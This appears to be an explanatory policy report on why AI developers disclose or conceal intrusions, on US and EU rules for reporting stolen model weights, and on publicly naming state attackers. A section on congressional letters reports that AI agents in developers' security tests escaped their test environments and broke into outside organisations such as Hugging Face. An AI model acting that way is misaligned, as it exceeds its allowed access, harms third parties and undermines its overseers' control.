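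The researchers also estimated when a manager would rather disclose an attack than stay silent. If a company says nothing, investors mark its shares down a little in case it is hiding an attack. The markdown equals the chance that it is hiding one multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack, which is 3.56%. A manager will therefore disclose an attack only if it did less damage than the markdown. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager will admit to, so the largest loss is twice the average, or 1.44%. Managers will disclose a loss that large only once investors see about a 40% chance (1.44/3.56) that the company is hiding an attack.

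Investors rarely have grounds for that much suspicion, but analysts and reporters can make them more suspicious. The companies in the sample that disclosed attacks had more analysts following them. They were also more likely to be technology companies, which the researchers used as a sign of high legal risk. The risk of lawsuits therefore discourages a company from admitting a breach, but it also makes getting caught hiding one more expensive.

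OpenAI and Anthropic have particular reason to consider investors' reactions because both are planning share offerings. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 and OpenAI followed within days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, which put the value of each company at nearly $1 trillion. If the study's one-month averages applied at that size, an attack the company disclosed would cost it about $7 billion, and one it hid would cost about $36 billion once discovered. These sums are only illustrations, because the percentages come from much smaller firms and an earlier decade. In July, soon after the filings, both companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations. The planned offerings evidently did not keep them silent, although OpenAI's victim, Hugging Face, had already announced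 its breach.

Concern for customers can also lead a developer to disclose an incident. OpenAI had to explain the Axios incident because it needed Mac users to update their apps. After the 2023 breach, users did not need to do anything. A company that discloses only incidents that affect customers will tend to report stolen passwords but not stolen research.

### Weak defences, watching intruders and uncertain culprits

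Anthropic says it discloses little about its security controls because details would help attackers, Khaleej Times reports. That is a good reason not to publish a map of the network, but a weaker reason to hide a break-in, because the intruder already knows how he got in and other attackers learn little from a bare statement that a break-in happened. Anthropic had also already admitted the general weakness in its August risk report.

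The argument is stronger if a developer can't fix the weakness quickly. Some of the changes Brianna Rosen called for, such as isolating systems from outside networks, could take months. The developer could announce what the intruder took and describe the method later.

Telling the public can also alert an intruder who is still inside. That risk justifies waiting until the security team has removed the intruder. If Google had finished doing so before it disclosed its breach, the removal took at most four weeks. The risk would not have justified OpenAI's silence, which lasted more than a year after the company told its entire staff.

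Investigators may ask a victim to keep quiet while they watch an intruder or prepare charges. Amir, Levi and Livne looked for such requests in cases where companies had hidden an attack and found none. They might not have been able to see a secret request from an intelligence agency, so their finding doesn't rule out this explanation in espionage cases. The FBI is very unlikely to have asked OpenAI to stay silent about the 2023 breach, because OpenAI had not told the bureau about it.

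A company that doesn't know who attacked it has a good reason not to name anyone, but it can still disclose the breach. Adobe announced an attack in 2010 without knowing whether it was part of Operation Aurora, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach in July 2026 without naming an operator. If either had blamed the most obvious suspect and been wrong, it would have had to retract the accusation as well as admit the breach.

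### Retaliation from the accused state

In February 2026 the American security company Palo Alto Networks reported that spies from a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" had broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the group to Beijing (Claims Journal, 2026). They said that the company's researchers were confident of the link, but that executives removed it because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. Weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto.

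Palo Alto first responded that "Attribution is irrelevant." Its spokesperson, Nicole Hockin, later called any suggested connection to China's procurement rules "speculative and false" and said the company had chosen the wording that would best inform and protect governments. The anonymous sources did not say which executives made the decision. But the company had blamed China for hacks before, most recently in September 2025, and it had a lot to lose in China, where it listed five offices and more than 70 people gave it as their employer on LinkedIn.

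The report still contained strong hints. The researchers noted that the hackers worked in the time zone that includes China and had targeted Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. A researcher at a rival company, SentinelOne, linked the activity to China under his own name. Leaving out the country therefore hid little from specialists, though a minister reading a summary might have missed the link to China. The Strategist's *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* criticised the decision not to name China as a sign that Western technology companies depend too much on Chinese money.

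The softer wording may not have protected Palo Alto. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) reported that China's internet regulator opened a security review of the company's products on 6 August. A similar review of the American chipmaker Micron in 2023 led to a ban on supplying critical infrastructure. But the regulator gave no specific reason for the Palo Alto review, which may have had nothing to do with attribution. ABC Color's *China abre una investigación de ciberseguridad a la estadounidense Palo Alto Networks* (2026) reported that it was part of a package of measures that followed new American import restrictions on 43 Chinese companies. According to SC Media's *China reviews Palo Alto Networks products, citing security concerns*, Palo Alto said the review did not affect its ability to serve customers in the region.

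Retaliation against employees is harder to dismiss than lost sales. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that companies with local staff have to ask whether they are putting those employees at risk. Google evidently considered this in 2010, when Drummond wrote that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge or involvement of employees in China.

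How much fear of retaliation deters an AI developer depends on its business. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and has repeatedly accused Chinese groups. Microsoft has large offices there and still publishes reports about China-aligned hackers, so a company exposed to retaliation may still name attackers.

### When silence is the cheaper choice

A hypothetical calculation shows how a sensible company can choose silence even when disclosure would help others. Suppose announcing the break-in would cost Aldergate $100 million in legal fees, lost contracts and staff time. If it stays silent and the story leaks, it will lose $400 million because it will look dishonest as well as careless. If the story doesn't leak, it will lose nothing more.

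Disclosure would cost Aldergate $100 million. Silence would cost an average of $400 million times the chance of a leak, so Aldergate saves money on average by staying silent if that chance is below 25%.

Now suppose that disclosure would also save other developers $60 million, because they would check their networks and catch the same intruder early. The net cost of disclosure to society is then $100 million minus $60 million, or $40 million. Silence has the same expected cost when the chance of a leak is 10%, so disclosure is better for society whenever the chance is higher than that.

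| Chance of a leak | Average cost of silence | Cost of disclosure to Aldergate | Cost of disclosure to everyone | Aldergate prefers | Better for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | $100 million | $40 million | Silence | Silence |
| 15% | $60 million | $100 million | $40 million | Silence | Disclosure |
| 30% | $120 million | $100 million | $40 million | Disclosure | Disclosure |

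When the chance of a leak is between 10% and 25%, Aldergate stays silent although disclosure would be better overall. A penalty for hiding breaches can close this gap. If Aldergate had to pay an extra $600 million when a hidden breach leaked, the leak would cost it $1 billion in total, and it would prefer to disclose whenever the chance of a leak was above 10%.

The example treats Aldergate's losses as losses to society, which is only partly true. If half of them were contracts that went to rivals and damages paid to customers, the rivals and customers would gain what Aldergate lost. Disclosure would then cost society $50 million and save other developers $60 million, so it would be worthwhile however small the chance of a leak.

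Aldergate could also warn other developers privately. Suppose this costs $5 million and raises the chance of a leak from 15% to 20%, because more people would know. The average cost to Aldergate is 5 + (0.05 × 400), or $25 million, which is much less than $100 million, and the other developers still save most of their $60 million. But Aldergate gets nothing back unless the others warn it in return someday.

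In practice, companies don't know how likely news of a breach is to leak, and the people who decide whether to disclose it may not be the ones harmed if it does. An executive who plans to leave within a year has less reason to worry about a scandal in two. Some have even profited from keeping quiet. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded their companies' shares while withholding news of attacks, and that this was less common where state law clearly required them to report.

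### What Congress asked in 2026

The clearest recent evidence of how AI developers handle embarrassing incidents involves their own AI agents rather than foreign spying. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them.

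Some of the delay came from failing to notice the breaches. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations during security tests, in one case as early as April. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found this only the week before, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Once it knew, it told the public within about a week, though it did not identify the victims. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulators for such mistakes. An intelligence service inside a developer's network would probably try harder than a test agent to avoid notice.

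On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to release their logs. The Next Web counted 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI, which contained 23 questions, and 22 signatures on the letter to Anthropic. Anthropic replied by the deadline of 24 August and OpenAI a week later. Neither released the logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

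Casar told both companies on 2 September that their answers were insufficient. In his letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not said whether it had reported the incident to law enforcement or any other government agency. He added that OpenAI's agents had first crossed its internet boundary on 26 May, and that the tests had continued after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. He also objected that OpenAI had given outside investigators only six days of supervised access, covering 26 June to 13 July.

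In his letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often its internal models had exceeded their permitted limits in the past year, or whether it had told anyone about those events. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three incidents. Casar replied that no outsider could test this without the logs.

Casar has a point about testing, but releasing everything would be risky because raw logs from a hacking test could contain working attack methods and stolen login details. OpenAI had also published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research study its agents' records, and Anthropic had promised a review by METR. A reviewer with full access and the freedom to publish could meet most of Casar's concerns, but OpenAI had restricted access. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, and none are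 publicly known.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked more directly about espionage. In letters dated 30 September, he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to explain how they protected their model weights and to provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access them illegally. Alper reported for Reuters that the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No answers to the letters had become public by early December.

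If AI developers disclosed every intrusion attempt they know about, they would fill the largest gap in the public record, since outsiders now have to guess the number. But the counts would be easy to misread. A developer that monitors its systems closely will find more attempts than one that doesn't, so the company with the longest list might be the best defended. Executives who expect headlines about a long list have another reason to keep it private.

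### Accusations can serve the accuser too

Naming China can also help a developer. It supports the case for penalties on the developer's Chinese rivals and for limits on chip exports, which slow those rivals. It can also make the breach look less careless, because customers are more forgiving of a company breached by a foreign intelligence service than of one breached by an amateur.

Critics have accused Anthropic of this kind of self-interest. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone can download. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict downloadable models, but Anthropic did not. According to Shepard and Eastland, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser,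 said Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threatened its business.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and had not signed the letter because it disagreed with the claim that such models make safeguards easier to develop. He called for mandatory safety testing of all models, including Anthropic's. But he also repeated his support for strong chip controls and for action against Chinese companies that misuse American models. Anthropic would plainly gain from the measures it does support, and his denial of the alleged ban doesn't rule that out.

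Policymakers do take up developers' accusations. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended penalizing "illicit extraction" and building an American alternative to the cheap Chinese models that many businesses use. Both measures would help American developers commercially. But the report also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so it did not simply repeat the companies' case.

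Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, but its accusation that Chinese companies distilled Claude on a huge scale may still be true. The interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a disinterested party can check. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 offered no such evidence, as *AI-enabled Intrusions* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2025) also noted. The company's distillation claims had some corroboration from other companies, but if those companies also compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot, they share Anthropic's interest.

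The two incentives conflict after a successful break-in, because a developer can't accuse China of it without admitting that its own defences failed. Accusing a group of distillation or misuse admits less, because the group used a service the developer sells to the public. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese groups of both, but neither is known to have publicly accused a state of successfully breaking into its own systems. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, is an exception. In January 2024 it said that a Russian state-sponsored group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email. OpenAI named a suspected China-based group for the phishing emails of 2024, which it says failed, but named nobody when it admitted in May 2026 that an attacker had taken some of its credentials. With so few cases the pattern could be coincidence, and OpenAI may not have known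 who was behind the later theft. Still, a reader who counts public accusations will probably underestimate how much of China's effort goes into break-ins rather than distillation and misuse.

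## What does the law require a developer to report?

In the United States, an AI developer might have no legal duty to report that a foreign state copied its model weights if no one was hurt. As of early December 2026, state laws on advanced AI require developers to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure is not yet in force, and the duty to inform investors applies only to companies that have registered shares with the securities regulator. The European Union comes closest to a clear rule, giving developers that signed its code of practice five days to report stolen weights confidentially.

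To compare the rules, suppose that, in a changed version of the Aldergate case, a state-backed intruder gets into the model storage and copies only the weights of the company's best model. Aldergate is American, also sells its models in Europe, earns more than $500 million a year and discovers the theft on Monday 1 March 2027. The most familiar reporting laws cover personal data, so they don't apply to the weights. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal information they have exposed, and EU data protection law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach.

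| Law | Does it cover the theft? | Trigger | Deadline | Who gets the report | Is it public? | Must it name the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Only if the company reports to the SEC and the theft is material | The company judges the incident material | Four business days, unless the Attorney General allows a delay | The SEC and investors | Yes | No |
| CIRCIA | Probably, once the final rule is in force | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has happened | 72 hours | CISA | No | It must give any identifying details it has |
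| California SB 53 | No | Theft of weights that causes death or injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised totals | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only anonymised totals | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The same | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Only anonymised totals | No |
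| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes for signatories, arguable for others | Awareness of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days | The EU's AI Office | No | No |

### The SEC's rule for public companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies that sell shares to the American public to report material cybersecurity incidents publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, but finding out what an intruder stole can easily take a week. Once it decides that the incident is material, it has four business days to file. If Aldergate were listed and judged the theft material on Wednesday 10 March, it would have until Tuesday 16 March.

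OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet subject to Item 1.05. Both are planning share offerings, but the duty begins only when a company's registration takes effect, and neither is known to have reached that point by early December. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already subject to it.

A theft discovered before an offering might still have to appear in the prospectus. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) quoted earlier guidance that companies must disclose material cyber incidents if leaving them out would make their other disclosures misleading. For example, a prospectus warning that someone might steal the weights would be misleading if someone had already stolen them.

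Whether the theft is material depends on the company. Aldergate would still have its own copy of the weights and could keep selling access to the model. The damage would come later, if the thief's country used the model to compete. A company that sells little besides access to its models would find it hard to argue that this damage is immaterial. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, could make the argument more plausibly. If a company decides that an incident is immaterial, it files nothing, and outsiders may never learn that it considered the question.

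The filing would be of limited use to other developers. The SEC required companies to report mainly an incident's impact, not its details, and dropped a proposal to make them report their progress on repairs, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*. The form doesn't require indicators or the attacker's identity. A company can volunteer an attribution, as Microsoft did when it reported the Midnight Blizzard breach on the form.

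The US Attorney General can delay a filing by up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Further extensions can bring the total to 120 days. JD Supra reports that the company applies through the FBI, and that a government agency can sometimes apply instead. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a company that applies but gets no answer in time must still file by the original date.

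A theft by a foreign state wouldn't automatically qualify, because the Justice Department considers the danger of disclosing an incident rather than the danger of the incident itself. Aldergate would have a stronger case if the intruder were still inside its network, or if an announcement would reveal how US intelligence learned of the theft.

### The federal rule that is not yet in force

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directed CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies.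 National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026), so it may or may not be in force when Aldergate finds the theft.

Under the proposal, a company would have 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believed that one had occurred, so Aldergate's deadline would be Thursday 4 March. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. Information technology is one of the sectors, although AI is not. Aldergate would probably be covered because it is well above the size of a small business. However, many commenters wanted a narrower scope, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that CISA may still redefine which companies the rule covers.

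The incident must also be substantial. One proposed test is a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The theft would probably meet this test on confidentiality alone, because the weights are no longer secret, even though copying them doesn't alter them or stop Aldergate from using them.

CIRCIA is the only law in the table that requires information about the attacker's identity. A company must report any identifying information it has about those it reasonably believes responsible. Aldergate would therefore have to report a well-founded suspicion of a foreign intelligence service, though only privately, and it could leave the answer blank if it had no idea who was responsible. The Act exempts reports from public-records requests and restricts their use in lawsuits and by regulators.

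Some developers have a separate duty, as cleared defence contractors, to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours. The duty protects military information and the systems that hold it, so it would not normally cover weights stored on purely commercial machines.

### Why the state laws miss the theft

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hugging Face is not known to have trained a model that large, so it probably would not have to report a break-in under any of them.

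The first type of critical safety incident in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act, is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same words. Nobody was hurt in the Aldergate theft, so the company doesn't have to report it in any of the three states.

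The injury condition probably applies to unauthorised access as well as exfiltration. If it applied only to exfiltration, a developer would have to report any intruder who opened the files but, unless injury resulted, not one who took them, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

California and New York both considered broader versions. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the injury condition. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's original law counted an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including harm made possible by the compromise or release of model weights. Aldergate might well have had to report under that version, since a hostile state could remove a stolen model's safeguards. New York then amended its law to bring it closer to California's.

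The other reportable event is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. The harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model itself does something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A theft of weights by human hackers therefore doesn't qualify, however valuable the weights are. The question would be harder if the hackers left the whole job to an AI agent, but copying doesn't deprive Aldergate of its weights, and a fall in its share value wouldn't count as lost property in New York. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 describes the same exclusion.

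The laws also set a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A dangerous model in hostile hands does not trigger this deadline unless the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose the thieves used Aldergate's model in 2028 to attack a hospital and a patient died. Aldergate might then have to report a theft it had known about for a year, if it could tell that the attackers had used its model. By then the report would be too late to help other developers catch the same intruder.

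When the laws apply, a developer has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it in a short, plain statement. It doesn't have to name an attacker. The deadline runs from discovery of the incident in California, and in the other two states from a reasonable belief that it happened. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. A $1 million fine would hardly have affected Aldergate's choice in the earlier calculation, where a leak cost it $400 million. But a confidential report costs a company much less than a public one, so a smaller penalty may be enough to make companies file one.

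The text of the Illinois law suggests that reporting starts in January 2027, because the legislature attached January 2028 to the duty to publish a safety framework and gave the reporting section no later date of its own. A summary by the vendor Carahsoft also gives January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028.

These laws put some indirect pressure on a developer whose weights are stolen. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their own rules. Aldergate could stay silent about the theft, but it couldn't claim to have followed a security rule it had broken. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, and the auditor must describe any material departures from the law. The developer can redact the published report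 to protect its security, so the public still might not learn of a theft.

The state laws don't mention research secrets. If someone stole a developer's notes and internal discussions, as happened to OpenAI in 2023, the developer would not have to report the theft under the weights provision, even if the thief were a government.

### Five days in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These companies must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

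The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Aldergate theft could qualify only as harm to property, and a company could dispute whether copying a file harms it.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is much clearer. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Those breaches expressly include exfiltration of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. Aldergate would have to send a first report by Saturday 6 March. It would then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolved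 the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover what happened, the causes and the response, but the code doesn't list the attacker's identity among the required contents. Officials have to protect confidential information they receive.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. A developer that didn't sign could argue that a harmless theft is not a serious incident. The reporting requirement may also not cover unreleased models, which a thief might prefer to steal, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market.

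An American signatory could therefore have to report a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days but have no duty to report it to the US federal government. The AI Office would not have to share the information with American agencies, and if it wanted to, it would have to respect the developer's confidentiality.

Britain has no law that specifically requires an AI developer to report stolen weights. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require some digital businesses, such as cloud providers, to report incidents that substantially affect their service, but copying a file of weights may not affect the service at all.

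### Confidential reports and public disclosure

Most of these laws require the developer to report confidentially to an agency, which may investigate or warn others. The law keeps the report from journalists and competitors. Only the SEC's rule requires public disclosure. Whether a report is confidential or public affects what a developer can safely include and who can act on it.

A developer can report earlier and in more detail when the report is confidential. On 4 March Aldergate might know only that someone had copied a very large file through an engineer's account. It could privately report the copying, the server's address and a tentative suspicion about the culprit, then correct the report a week later. Publishing the same uncertain information could prompt lawsuits or alert the intruder.

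The report helps other developers only if the agency acts on it. CIRCIA makes CISA responsible for warning others about campaigns without identifying the victims. The state laws allow officials to forward incident reports to the federal government but don't require it, and nobody has to warn a rival developer. A developer that wants its competitors to check their networks has to use the voluntary channels.

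Public disclosure allows people outside the government to act. Customers can ask whether the company's security has improved, investors can reprice its shares, and a small developer that no agency contacted can look for the same intruder. Disclosure also puts pressure on officials. If only CISA knew of the theft, nobody outside the agency could ask why it had not acted, or notice that it had received five such reports in a year. But a public statement that includes no indicators may alarm customers without helping them defend themselves.

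As a compromise, California must publish anonymised yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, with Illinois's first due by January 2029. Anonymised totals work well when thousands of hospitals or banks report, because readers can't tell which one an entry describes. But perhaps only a dozen companies train models above the threshold, so if a summary mentioned stolen weights, readers would try to guess whose they were. The states must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security or trade secrets, so officials may publish very little.

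A staged rule would avoid some of these problems. A developer could report to the government within days and publish an account a few months later. The SEC's national-security delay already works roughly this way, but it covers only material incidents at public companies, and only when the Attorney General agrees in time.

### The proposal for an AI review board

Even a public report gives only the company's own account. In *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, Egan and Nie (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, propose an independent board to investigate serious incidents involving AI and publish its findings. They model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 with members from federal agencies and private companies.

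The old board's best-known case closely resembled the theft scenario. In 2023 Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud systems and read US government email. The board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft had its own reasons to cooperate, since the government was both victim and customer, but no reporting law would have produced the board's account of what went wrong.

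The board's members worked part-time, it had little money, and it couldn't compel anyone to hand over evidence. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025 while it was investigating Salt Typhoon. Egan and Nie want the new board to have its own budget, the power to issue subpoenas, and full-time members, including some from civil society. Subpoena power would have mattered after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI decided how long outside investigators could see its records and which weeks those records covered.

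A board with subpoena power might also make developers less candid. If its findings could be used in a customer's lawsuit, Aldergate's lawyers would advise engineers to write down as little as possible. Egan and Nie acknowledge that companies fear liability, and they want Congress to give lasting legal protection to those that share information. Australia's new review board, which the American one inspired, investigates without assigning fault. Choosing members would also be difficult, because many of the people who understand how a leading developer stores its weights work for its competitors. Full-time members who had left their companies would have fewer conflicts of interest than part-time ones, though some would still own shares in their former employers.

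Egan and Nie wrote in response to GTG-1002, so they focus on attackers who use AI against other people. A break-in at a developer by human hackers would not clearly fall within the board's remit unless Congress added it. The board would also need to hear about the theft. Egan and Nie cite an average of eight months for organisations to identify and contain a data breach. Every deadline in the table starts only once the company knows or believes that an incident has happened. If Aldergate found the theft and no law required a report, the board would depend on Aldergate to volunteer it.

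## Does naming a state change what it does?

Naming a state seldom stops it from spying, as far as anyone can tell. The best evidence that naming can work is the case of China, whose hackers were caught in far fewer American companies in 2016 than in 2013. But the United States also charged Chinese officers and threatened sanctions in those years, and the hacking later picked up. Governments also name attackers to warn other victims or win over allies, and an accusation can do that even if the spying continues.

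### What naming is meant to achieve

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) defines success as achieving whatever the accusing government set out to do, so the same accusation can succeed at one aim and fail at another. The table covers the main aims discussed in the paper and adds sanctions, which the paper treats as a step that may follow an accusation.

| Aim | What success would look like | What could be mistaken for it |
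|---|---|---|
| Deter the attacker | The state attempts fewer intrusions than it otherwise would have | The state hides its intrusions better |
| Slow the attacker down | The group spends months replacing its tools | The group had planned a break |
| Warn other victims | Other organisations find the intruder or fix the flaw sooner | Many people read the advisory |
| Build a coalition | Allies share evidence and join later penalties | Allies sign a statement and do nothing else |
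| Justify sanctions | Sanctions follow and cost the target something | Sanctions fall on a company with no business abroad |
| Set a norm | States keep to a limit even when breaking it would pay | States promise to keep to it |

Warning victims is the easiest of these to achieve. In 2020 the NSA's Anne Neuberger explained why her agency had identified Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, as exploiting a particular software flaw. She said network administrators have more flaws than they have time or money to fix, but move quickly when they learn that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting one. A company can find an intruder using only a hash, but naming the state may persuade a busy company to look.

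Setting a norm depends on choosing the right case. In April 2018 the Dutch caught four GRU officers in a car parked near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch and British prime ministers called this an attack on global rules. Egloff and Smeets doubt that it was a good case, because much political espionage breaks the same legal principle and the NSA is known to have entered the United Nations' networks. They suggest calling out acts that the accuser and its allies do not want to commit themselves, such as industrial espionage. The theft of an AI developer's research to help a foreign competitor would fit.

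### When a government should hold back

Egloff and Smeets sort the considerations for publicly naming a state into intelligence, the incident's severity, the geopolitical situation and what the government can do next. They argue that more naming isn't always better, but they don't offer a formula.

A government should hesitate to name a state if it can identify the hackers but not their relationship to that state. The accused government can deny involvement more easily when the link is weaker. Egloff and Smeets use researcher Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility, which runs from operations a government carries out itself to ones it tries to stop. The "state-ignored" category, near the end with the least responsibility, covers cases where the government knows about an intrusion by others but won't act. The September advisory's claim that China was "likely" aware of distillation fits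 roughly there.

Publicly naming a state can also make an agency lose its sources. If the NSA has been watching the server that Aldergate's intruder uses, he may abandon it after a public accusation, and an allied agency watching the same server may lose its view too. Occasionally an agency gains information instead, because if it is still watching, it can see how the intruder cleans up. The attacker's loss depends on his tools. He may need months to replace an expensive, previously unseen program, but the group behind GTG-1002 relied mostly on free tools, so publishing a list of them would have done it little harm.

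The same accusation can help or spoil a negotiation, depending on when it is made. A government can also complain privately first and go public only if the intrusions continue. If prosecutors hope for an arrest, saying nothing may be better still. In July 2025, Italian police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, whom the United States accuses of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. The American charges had been secret until then, and he might not have gone to Italy if he had known about them.

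An accused state may retaliate against companies, as Palo Alto Networks reportedly feared when it left China out of its report. A wrong accusation can do more lasting damage, because it gives an innocent state a grievance and makes the accuser's next claim easier to dismiss. Even a correct accusation may not be believed. Experts doubted the American claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014 until the FBI released more evidence.

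### When it pays to tolerate an attack

When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show that a victim may know who attacked it and still prefer silence, since blaming the attacker without responding can make the victim look weak.

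The model has one attacker and one victim. If the attacker is vulnerable to blame, an accusation hurts it and helps the victim, but otherwise the accusation hurts only the victim. A "knowledgeable" victim can tell which kind of attacker it faces, while any other victim has to guess. Staying silent also hurts the victim, for example through public anger at a government that does nothing.

Suppose the US government is deciding whether to blame a state for the break-in at Aldergate. Blaming the state gains 30 points if the state is vulnerable and loses 50 if it isn't. Staying silent loses 10. Blame is then the better choice only if the chance that the state is vulnerable exceeds (50 − 10)/(30 + 50), or 50%. If angry members of Congress raise the loss from silence to 34, the threshold falls to 20%. The government would then accuse the state on much weaker grounds, even though it had learned nothing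 new about the break-in.

An attacker that is vulnerable to blame weighs its gain from an attack against the damage blame would do. If Aldergate's research notes are worth $300 million to a state and blame would cost it $2 billion, the theft pays only if the chance of blame is below 15%. An attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame always attacks, whatever the victim knows.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution and should concentrate on making attacks less rewarding or blame more damaging. This is somewhat too pessimistic even in their own model, where the state would leave the research notes alone if better attribution raised the chance of blame from 10% to 20%. But better attribution makes no difference if the attacker's gain is larger than the damage from blame, or if the attacker isn't vulnerable to blame.

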